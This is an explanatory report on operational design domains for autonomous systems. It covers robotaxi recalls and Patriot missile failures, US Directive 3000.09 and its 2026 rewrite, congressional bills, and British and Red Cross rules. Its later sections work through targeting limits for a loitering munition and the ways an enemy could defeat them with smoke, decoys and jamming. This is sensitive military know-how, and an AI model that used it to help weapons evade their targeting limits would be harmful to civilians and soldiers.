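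Waymo told officials that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco described long waits for emergency dispatchers and three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like poor operational management, not a software failure in the cars.

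Waymo paused its service during the outage and sent its cars back to their depots in waves. It has since promised to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added out of caution.

### Floodwater, closed lanes and school buses

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. A runtime monitor would have added little, because the car had already detected that it was leaving the conditions it was built for but had no rule requiring it to stop.

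NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) the same day, excluding further conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo enforced the change through weather controls and new maps on all 3,791 vehicles. These measures keep cars away from some of the water, which editing the ODD document alone would not do. The restriction was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on a final one when it filed the recall.

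Construction zones on freeways have been harder to exclude. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where roadworks were active. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report does not give the cause for each car, so some cars may have recognised the zone and entered it anyway.

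Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. Its cars were involved in another eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None led to a collision or injury. California restricted the company's permit on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, and its interim remedy was to keep them off freeways.

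The June update was a new version, which Waymo had presumably tested against the earlier failures, but the cars still mishandled some closed lanes in the autumn. Banning freeways is far more dependable, because a car can check from its map and position whether it is on one, without interpreting cones.

Some failures appear only after a software update, which is why a developer has to test each version again. From September 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes drove on while children could still be boarding. The cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but it caused this behaviour only after an update changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then treated the car as being in the bus's way and moved it. Waymo corrected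 the fault in November, after 12 citations and no collisions.

School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so these cars had probably not left their ODD at all. The correction did not end the problem either. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, on a clear, dry morning, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The query was justified, but the human assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. Federal investigators were later looking into another such event on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

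### The clock error at Dhahran

Handwritten software can also leave its design conditions without anyone noticing. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriots, the US Army's air-defence missiles, was guarding the nearby air base but never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to a small error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

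Engineers originally designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery would move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

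When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it was switched on, and had to convert this count to seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, much as one third is in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Each tenth of a second therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours this adds up:

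100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The audit office calculated how far the range gate shifted as the error grew:

| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
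| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot loses its target once the gate has shifted by half or more, which takes about 20 hours. After 100 hours the shift was five times as large, and the radar was searching in the wrong place. The battery launched no interceptor at the Scud, which might have got through even if the radar had tracked it correctly.

Israeli crews had noticed the drift and measured it with data recorders. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received their finding that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Since the error grows in proportion to time, a short calculation would have given the 20-hour limit, but nobody made it because officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but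 did not specify how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The crew could have found out how long the battery had been running, but the warning about "very long run times" gave them no number to compare it with. The delivery van's rule about "clear markings" has the same weakness. If the warning had specified 20 hours, the crew could have restarted the computer every few hours, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero.

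### Patriots and friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot air defense system misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but it received no reply, probably because of a fault on the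 Tornado.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been taught to react quickly and trust the system, and had trained mostly on generic threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of friendly flights. Somebody must have known about that shortage before the battery went into service, but the battery operated anyway. The crew apparently never realised they were looking at an aircraft. The board thought that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

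The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war in a summary published in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed each of the roughly 60 Patriot units, there would have been almost 2.5 million encounters with friendly aircraft, and an error rate of one in a million would have caused two or three wrongful engagements. Real encounters were fewer, but as with monitors for rare exits from an operational design domain, even a very low false-alarm rate is dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

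Its recommendations included better identification of friendly aircraft, better sharing of information between units, and more involvement and control by the operators.

### Noticed and unnoticed exits

| Case | Built for | Conditions met | Noticed in time? | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, from 2016 | Roads without crossing traffic; attentive drivers | Crossing traffic; inattentive drivers | No | 1 death in Florida; 14 in the frontal crashes NHTSA reviewed | Stronger checks on attention |
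| Cruise, 2023 | Pulling over with nobody under the car | A person under the car | No; it detected only wheel slip | 1 serious injury | Stay still after such a collision |
| Waymo power cut, 2025 | A manageable number of requests for help | Dark signals across a third of the city | Yes, by the cars | Congestion; obstructed emergency vehicles | Outage information for the cars |
| Waymo flood, 2026 | Roads a car can cross | Deep water | Yes, but the car drove on | An empty car swept away | Tighter weather and map limits |
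| Waymo freeways, 2026 | Open lanes | Construction zones | Not always | None reported | Software update, then no freeways |
| Patriot, 1991 | A few hours of operation | Over 100 hours | Not at Dhahran | 28 deaths | Software update, one day late |
| Patriot, 2003 | Heavy missile attack | Mostly friendly aircraft | No | 3 deaths | More operator control recommended |

A simple check, with no learned monitor, could have detected two of the unnoticed exits. A map could have shown that a Tesla was on a road with junctions, and the Patriot's computer was already counting the tenths of a second that made its error grow. These cases support the advice to enforce as much of an ODD as possible with instruments. However, a system has to interpret a scene to recognise the person under the Cruise car or the cones on the freeway.

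Detecting that a system had left its design domain did little good where nobody had prepared an adequate response. The flooded car needed a rule to stop, and the cars in the power cut needed more assistants. A developer who reports only how many exits a monitor detects would miss both problems.

The Tesla, Cruise and Waymo cars all rely on learned models, although the reports do not always identify one as a cause. The clearest examples of a model at fault are Cruise's prediction that the pedestrian would be out of the way and the change to Waymo's predictions that led its cars to pass school buses. The Patriot had no learned model in either war. Engineers wrote its rules, including the overly broad definition of an anti-radiation missile.

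The Patriot cases are still relevant to frozen models, because the trouble came from using fixed software under conditions its designers had not assumed. If anything, such failures are harder to predict in a learned model. Auditors could read the Patriot's instructions and calculate the clock error to a ten-thousandth of a second. The error also grew linearly, so eight hours of data were enough to predict its size after 20. Nobody can read a neural network in this way, and its errors need not grow steadily as conditions move away from those in training, so a model may handle wet roads without trouble until one particular reflection appears.

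The Patriot's designers could have written down a limit on running time because they understood the code. A developer who tests a learned model across its whole ODD may discover limits that nobody would have thought to write down, but only if the tests reach them. An endurance test would also have revealed the Patriot's clock error, but the Army ran one only after the war.

### What the investigations leave out

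Investigators usually start work after someone has been hurt or has complained. A quiet exit, in which a car crosses a patch of ice without skidding, leaves no file. The number a certifier wants is the probability of harm once a system is outside its domain:

P(harm | outside) = harmful exits / all exits

Investigations can show how leaving the operational design domain leads to harm, but not how often it does, because they don't establish the total number of exits. With 10 known harmful exits, the probability that an exit causes harm is 10% if there were 100 exits in all, and 0.01% if there were 100,000.

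Even the crash counts are incomplete, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports only of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA found that airbags had deployed in 18% of crashes reported to the police, so it did not rely on simply comparing manufacturers' crash rates. US companies must also report crashes involving driver assistance, and the form asks whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). NHTSA has withheld some answers from the public data because several companies claimed that they were confidential business information, so outsiders cannot use these data to count ODD exits, even among reported crashes.

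The companies involved also supply much of the evidence. Waymo wrote the recall reports that describe its own failures, and Cruise paid for the investigation of its crash. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm that investigated the crash had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that its report contains almost nothing about their dealings with each other. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. Still, a company has little reason to invent failures, so readers can trust the failures it reports more than the absence of others.

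The selection of incidents can also make a system look worse than it is. The Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco attracted more attention than those that passed thousands of unlit traffic signals without trouble. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A list of recalls is not enough to confirm or refute that figure.

Recording normal operation can help operators find some cases where a system has left its design conditions unnoticed. Waymo found its first known school-bus error through its own monitoring, before any citation. The Israelis found the Patriot's drift in recorder data two weeks before the Dhahran attack, while American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down. Such records are harder to obtain and easier to keep secret in war, and the public knows far less about why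 drones fail in Ukraine than about why a robotaxi stopped at a dark traffic light.

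## How do military rules bound the conditions a weapon is approved for?

Military rules tie a weapon's approval to the surroundings, targets and countermeasures its developers prepared for. These conditions amount to an ODD, though the rules mostly don't use that term and describe the conditions in words where a civil ODD would use figures. A detailed public example is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

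The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular tank formation.

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area, searches for a target with its camera and dives into it. The developer trained its model on pictures of tanks in open farmland in summer, then froze the weights. If an operator picks out one tank on a screen and the munition follows only that one, it is semi-autonomous. If it may attack any tank it finds, it is autonomous, because choosing a type of tank does not count as selecting a specific group of targets.

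### What the directive requires

The directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which contain the passage closest to the definition of an ODD. The "reliable" principle requires an AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and requires testing to show that it is safe and effective within them.

Testing must also give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This makes the opponent part of the test conditions, whereas civil standards mostly treat attacks as a secondary concern. The munition's testers would have to try it against netting, decoy tanks and jamming, but the directive doesn't specify how many trials are enough. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 trials without a failure against one kind of decoy are still compatible with a failure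 rate of about 10%. The standard of testing has to match the consequences of attacking the wrong target, but the directive has no equivalent of aviation's levels A to D.

The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a developer cannot excuse a mistaken attack by saying that the enemy created unusual conditions. In this respect the directive is stricter than a civil approval, which applies only inside the ODD. It is looser about how much failure is acceptable. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no figure. A weapon that never attacked would not satisfy this requirement, because it would not meet its mission objectives.

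A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and within other relevant environmental and operational limits. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A commander might limit a munition to a 10 km by 10 km square and 20 minutes. The munition can check the time with a clock and its location with satellite positioning, unless the enemy jams the positioning signal. The other limits are harder to enforce. If the commander assumed clear air, for example, the munition has to detect any mist that forms.

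Unlike a car's ODD, these limits can change with every mission, but commanders may still use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires further testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. The armed service that owns the weapon must also monitor the operational environment for changes that require more tests. A frozen model may therefore need new tests when only its environment has changed.

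The directive requires proof, before the weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It does not require a frozen model. Quick reprogramming is valuable against an enemy who keeps repeating a trick that works, but each retrained version needs its own tests, and faster updates leave less time for testing.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, when it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

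A modified version needs new approval at both stages if it falls outside the approved scope because one of these differs substantially:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operational environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures the Pentagon expects.

If the developer retrained the munition to find lorries in towns, it would clearly need a new review. A winter version for the same farmland is harder to judge, because the directive does not define "substantially". A working group of Pentagon officials advises on such cases when a service asks.

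The clause covers modified versions, but it is unclear whether approval still holds for the original, unmodified munition if the enemy introduces an unexpected decoy. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that a "monitoring regime" can identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and the use of the weapon. That regime should lead to new tests, but the directive does not expressly require commanders to stop using the munition while they wait for the results.

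### Exemptions and the waiver

Many weapons with autonomous functions are exempt from the senior review, although they still need testing and ordinary procurement approval. All purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases, crewed vehicles or ships, as long as they target objects and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

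A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles under a crew's supervision would probably be exempt. There are reasons to treat such a system differently: it stays close to what it protects, and an incoming missile leaves no time for long deliberation. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and the software can select the wrong one. In 2003, a Patriot's software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile in a similar role.

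The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons includes "fire and forget" missiles, even those that find their target only after launch. These missiles rely on the crew's procedures to make it likely that only chosen targets are in view when the homing sensor switches on. Having nothing else in view that the missile could home in on is an operating condition, which the crew enforces because the missile cannot. The delivery van's operator also enforces an operating condition by keeping the van in the depot when snow is forecast.

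Mines, cyber weapons and unarmed drones are outside the directive altogether, as is software that is not itself part of a weapon.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the rules on testing or on breaking off an attack, so those still apply. However, no senior official then has to verify that the weapon meets them, and the directive sets no end date for waivers.

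### Compared with a civil ODD

| | Civil ODD | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Named attributes with measurable limits | "Intended operational environments", with no required format |
| Who sets them | The manufacturer | Senior officials approve the scope; commanders set time and area for each mission |
| Conditions nobody mentioned | Inside or outside, depending on the stated default | No stated default |
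| Opponents | Foreseeable misuse and some physical attacks | Expected countermeasures are part of the approved scope |
| Detecting an exit | Level 3 and 4 features should monitor and enforce the ODD | No on-board monitor named; the weapon's owner must watch for changes |
| After an exit | A person takes over, or the system reaches a minimal risk condition | Break off the attack or get further input from the operator |
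| New versions | New tests, and evidence that the old record still applies | New tests; new senior approval if the scope differs substantially |
| Acceptable risk | A figure in aviation; left open in UL 4600 | "Acceptable levels", with no figure |

For a frozen model, the most serious omission is measurable ranges. Nobody can calculate what share of "farmland" the tests covered. If the munition's approval instead specified visibility of at least 3 km, a height of 300 to 800 m, no snow on the ground, and tracked vehicles at least 6 m long, an engineer could check every recorded mission against those limits. The engineer would also know at once that a winter version fell outside them.

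The directive does not prevent a service from writing such limits. A single policy has to cover torpedoes as well as drones, so the specific figures belong in the documents for each weapon, which the public usually cannot read. The directive requires officials to draw up "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that contain no AI. For AI, the phrase applies to requirements for putting the ethical principles into practice.

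The rules also don't require a runtime monitor that checks whether the munition's images still resemble those used in testing. The rule on breaking off implies that a weapon can detect when it has run out of time or left its area, and the ethical principles call for an ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", but neither requires this check. The organisation must run the "monitoring regime", and its analysts may discover a change only after the weapon has attacked.

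### The rewrite of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no published revision was known by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text without announcing it. The January 2023 clauses are therefore the latest that outsiders can read, and it is not known which of them the update will keep.

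The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards.

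The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which is what a bounded approval certifies. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". SAE International, by contrast, expects a Level 4 car not to drive outside its ODD. The robustness demand is understandable for a weapon, because an enemy will try to push it out of its domain, but it is hard to verify. Once testers have tried the weapon in a specified condition, they could add that condition to the intended ones, which would leave only untested conditions outside.

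The memorandum would also help prevent unauthorized changes to a frozen model, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The context is a dispute with suppliers over who controls deployed AI, but the effect resembles configuration control in aviation.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hurried update could weaken safeguards such as geographical limits, the ability to end an attack and resistance to manipulation. Gallego also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing allied soldiers or civilians so that the host country would restrict US access to its bases. Civil regulators rarely have to consider this danger.

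A Pentagon official responded to such worries in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text is less strict. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and expressly allows weapons that select and attack targets without further operator input. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that possible changes concerned him less because the armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons.

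### Testing in the defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may write some of the clauses into law before the Pentagon publishes its rewrite of the directive. A secretary of defense, who can change a directive, could not then change those clauses without Congress. The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill contain rival plans. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

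The Senate committee's rules would turn the directive's review process into law and add criteria for verification and testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. This last provision comes closer to requiring a monitor than anything in the directive's text, but it depends on a working radio link to deliver the data and a person to notice the problem.

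The Senate text would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would include some of the cases that accident investigations miss, where a weapon left its approved conditions without causing harm. It would not record how often the weapons operated without incident.

The same text makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the office had too few people to apply the testing criteria, even well-drafted criteria would do little.

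*Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a committee bill, has a separate section on an alternative testing pathway for selected programmes. A House Armed Services Committee provision would create a central register of the country's test facilities and allow regional test hubs. This could make it easier to find a range with the right terrain or weather, which matters if approval depends on tests in realistic environments.

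The House committee also wanted to widen the directive by having the Pentagon write rules for AI that supports planning, develops targets or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The present rules may require senior review for a model that picks a target and attacks it, but not for one that picks the same target for a person to approve. The committee's version would close that gap. However, it is harder to define the conditions a planning model is approved for, because its inputs are reports, maps and databases from anywhere, and a database can be out of date without looking unusual.

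### British policy, legal reviews and the Red Cross

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy covers AI throughout defence, from weapons to office software. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Under the principle of reliability, a system must meet its design and deployment criteria and perform within acceptable limits. The ministry has to keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context. The term "new context" serves much the same purpose as the American phrase "intended operational environments", and is equally hard to measure. The British wording also explicitly allows for systems that change in use, for which a one-time approval of a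 frozen version would not be enough.

Both countries also review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Britain is bound by the protocol. The United States never ratified it but reviews weapons under its own rules. The Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, another review before fielding, and a review of any modifications.

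The words "some or all circumstances" make the review partly about operating conditions. Lawyers could find the munition lawful over empty farmland but unlawful in a crowded town, and limit their approval accordingly. To do so, they need to know how often the model confuses a tractor with a tank under different conditions. If the tests took place only in summer fields, the lawyers have no error rate for a town and would have to guess or withhold approval there. Article 36 does not require specific tests, and no international body checks the result. States normally judge a weapon by its expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse, so a narrow description of the expected use makes a favourable finding easier.

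In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed binding limits on autonomous weapons for every state. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, by duration, area and scale of use, and by situation, for instance allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also called for human supervision, with time to intervene and switch the weapon off.

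A simple estimate shows how the limits would work on the munition:

expected mistakes per mission = civilian look-alikes per km² × area searched × chance of mistaking one for a target

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two tractors per km², that the munition searches its whole 100 km² area in 20 minutes, and that it mistakes one tractor in 1,000 for a tank. The expected number of mistakes per mission is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, or about one in five missions. If the commander cuts the search to five minutes, the munition covers only 25 km² and the expected number falls to 0.05. Keeping it away from farms at harvest time would reduce the number of tractors it encounters, and allowing only targets with a distinctive shape should make it less likely to mistake a tractor for a target.

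If tractors are evenly spread, halving the search area halves the expected mistakes whatever the model's error rate, so limits on time and area help even when nobody knows that rate. But they cannot make the total acceptable if the rate is very high. In snow, the munition might mistake one tractor in ten for a target, and even the five-minute search would then produce an expected five mistakes if the munition could keep attacking. In practice, it would probably destroy itself on the first tractor it attacked. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is meant to exclude such cases, but the Red Cross did not set a figure for how predictable a weapon must be.

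The American directive lets each commander choose the time and area, whereas the Red Cross proposal would impose limits on the commander too. The directive also contains no general ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although its exemptions for defence against objects do not cover such weapons.

### Too loose or too slow?

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for failing to define an "appropriate" level of human judgment or specify who decides. It also objected that the new edition had replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide. The clauses on senior approval still use "must", so the choice of verb matters less in those clauses than the missing definition.

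Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and only sets requirements. Critics who want firm limits can take this as confirming their complaint. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) find in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals in Congress also leave important gaps in civilian protection.

Others worry about delay. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated after six months. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. Speaking about the procurement of its own weapons, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth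 issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

That remark was about buying weapons that destroy drones, not about Directive 3000.09, which would exempt many such weapons from senior review anyway. But the directive sets no deadline for a review, so a developer cannot know how long approval will take. Uncertainty about what needs approval can also cause delay. Lawfare described the 2012 version's lack of clarity as a shadow over the development of new weapons, and the 2023 revision added a flowchart and the working group to help. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the policy more helpful without adding major limits.

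Some of the confusion is about the definitions that determine whether a weapon goes to senior review. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating these definitions over replacing them.

Measurable limits would partly address both complaints. If the munition's approval gave figures for visibility, height and vehicle size, officials could quickly decide whether a new version needed review, and an inspector could check whether a commander had stayed within the limits. But an enemy who knew that the approval required 3 km of visibility, for example, could use smoke to reduce visibility below that limit.

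## Can a contested battlefield be specified tightly enough?

A developer can specify parts of a contested battlefield tightly, such as where a weapon may search and for how long. Other conditions depend on the enemy, who may lay smoke, hide vehicles, build decoys, or try to jam or destroy the weapon. The weapon often has no instrument that can measure these conditions. Approval for such a setting therefore rests partly on limits that the weapon's users can enforce and partly on guesses about the enemy.

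The loitering munition used against tanks over summer farmland shows how tightly a battlefield can be specified. Suppose its operator normally confirms every target on a screen, but jamming can cut the radio link at any moment. When the link is cut, the munition's frozen model has to recognise tanks without the operator, and the approval has to state the conditions in which it may do so.

### An ODD for a drone that has lost its link

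The table gives a short restrictive ODD for the munition after it loses contact. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Limit | Check before launch | Check on board | Can the enemy change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since losing the link | Up to 20 minutes | Commander sets it | Clock | No |
| Search area | A square of 10 km by 10 km | Commander sets it | Satellite positioning or terrain matching | Can jam or falsify the signal |
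| Height above ground | 300 to 800 m | Flight plan | Altimeter | Hardly |
| Ground | Farmland without snow | Recent pictures | Only roughly | Hardly |
| Light | At least 1,000 lux | Time of day, forecast | Light sensor | No, but can wait for dusk |
| Visibility | At least 3 km | Forecast | Only roughly | Yes, with smoke |
| Target type | Tracked vehicles at least 6 m long | Intelligence reports | Only by the model | Yes, with disguises |
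| Target's appearance | At least three-quarters visible | No | Only by the model | Yes |
| Decoys | Only kinds that testers have tried | Intelligence reports | Only by the model | Yes |
| Civilians | None within 100 m of the target | Surveillance | Only by the model | Can move among them |
| Surrendering soldiers | None within 100 m of the target | No | No dependable check | Depends on each soldier |

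The time limit is the most dependable entry, because the enemy cannot interfere with the munition's clock. It also backs up the area limit. A munition that flies at 100 km/h for 20 minutes can travel at most about 33 km, ignoring wind, even if its navigation has failed completely.

A drone may still be able to stay within its area limit when satellite positioning is jammed. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported by Euromaidan Press (2026), drones without satellite positioning can locate themselves by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images. This method needs no radio signal, but it needs a camera and another vision model, so smoke or fresh snow might make it fail.

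Checks made before launch go out of date. If a surveillance drone finds no civilians in the square at 10:00 and the munition attacks at 10:30, the commander is relying on information that is half an hour old. The ODD could limit the age of that information to, say, 15 minutes, and a clock could enforce the limit.

The last five rows are much weaker. The system relies on the model alone to distinguish a tank from a decoy, so if the model classifies a decoy as a tank, the attack will also be classified as inside the ODD. The driverless tractor had the same problem with tall visitors, but decoys are designed to cause the error.

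An ODD this narrow would also leave out most of what armies use drones for, so commanders would soon ask for a wider one. Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video in 2025, according to defence ministry figures in DroneXL (2026). Heavy armour accounted for 29,000 of them, or 3.5%, and adding the 62,000 strikes on light vehicles raises the share to 11%. Nearly a third of all the strikes hit people.

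### Average error when the enemy chooses the conditions

A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a system fail, such as camouflage, decoys or jamming. Suppose the munition's model misidentifies 2% of the vehicles it meets in normal conditions, and 40% when the enemy uses one particular countermeasure. If the countermeasure appears in a share *q* of engagements, then

average error = (1 − *q*) · 2% + *q* · 40%

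The same model has an average error of 3.9% when the enemy uses the countermeasure in 5% of engagements and 32.4% when the enemy uses it in 80%. The van's error rate rose in a similar way during its snowy week, but snow doesn't fall more often because the van handles it badly. An enemy will use a countermeasure more often once it works, so an average over last year's conditions is the wrong measure for a weapon.

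An enemy can even influence how often a weapon meets bad weather, by choosing when to move. In October and November 2025, cloud and rain limited Ukrainian drone flights around Pokrovsk, and Russian troops took advantage by infiltrating in larger groups, according to the Institute for the Study of War, which does not consider the weather decisive. If fog covers an area 10% of the time but the enemy makes half its moves in fog, a weapon will meet fog in about half its engagements. Tests based on weather records alone would therefore include too little fog.

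A safer measure is the worst case. Let *C* be the set of conditions the enemy can bring about, *e*(*c*) the model's error rate in condition *c*, and π(*c*) how often that condition occurs. Then

Σ π(*c*) · *e*(*c*) ≤ max *e*(*c*), over all *c* in *C*

The left side is the average error and the right side is the largest error in any single condition. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the right side is an upper bound on the average error for every mix of conditions the enemy might choose from *C*. For this model, the bound is 40%.

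The developer can also use the worst case to decide what to improve. Cutting the normal error from 2% to 1% would reduce the average under heavy use of the countermeasure only from 32.4% to 32.2%, while cutting the error under the countermeasure from 40% to 10% would reduce it to 8.4%.

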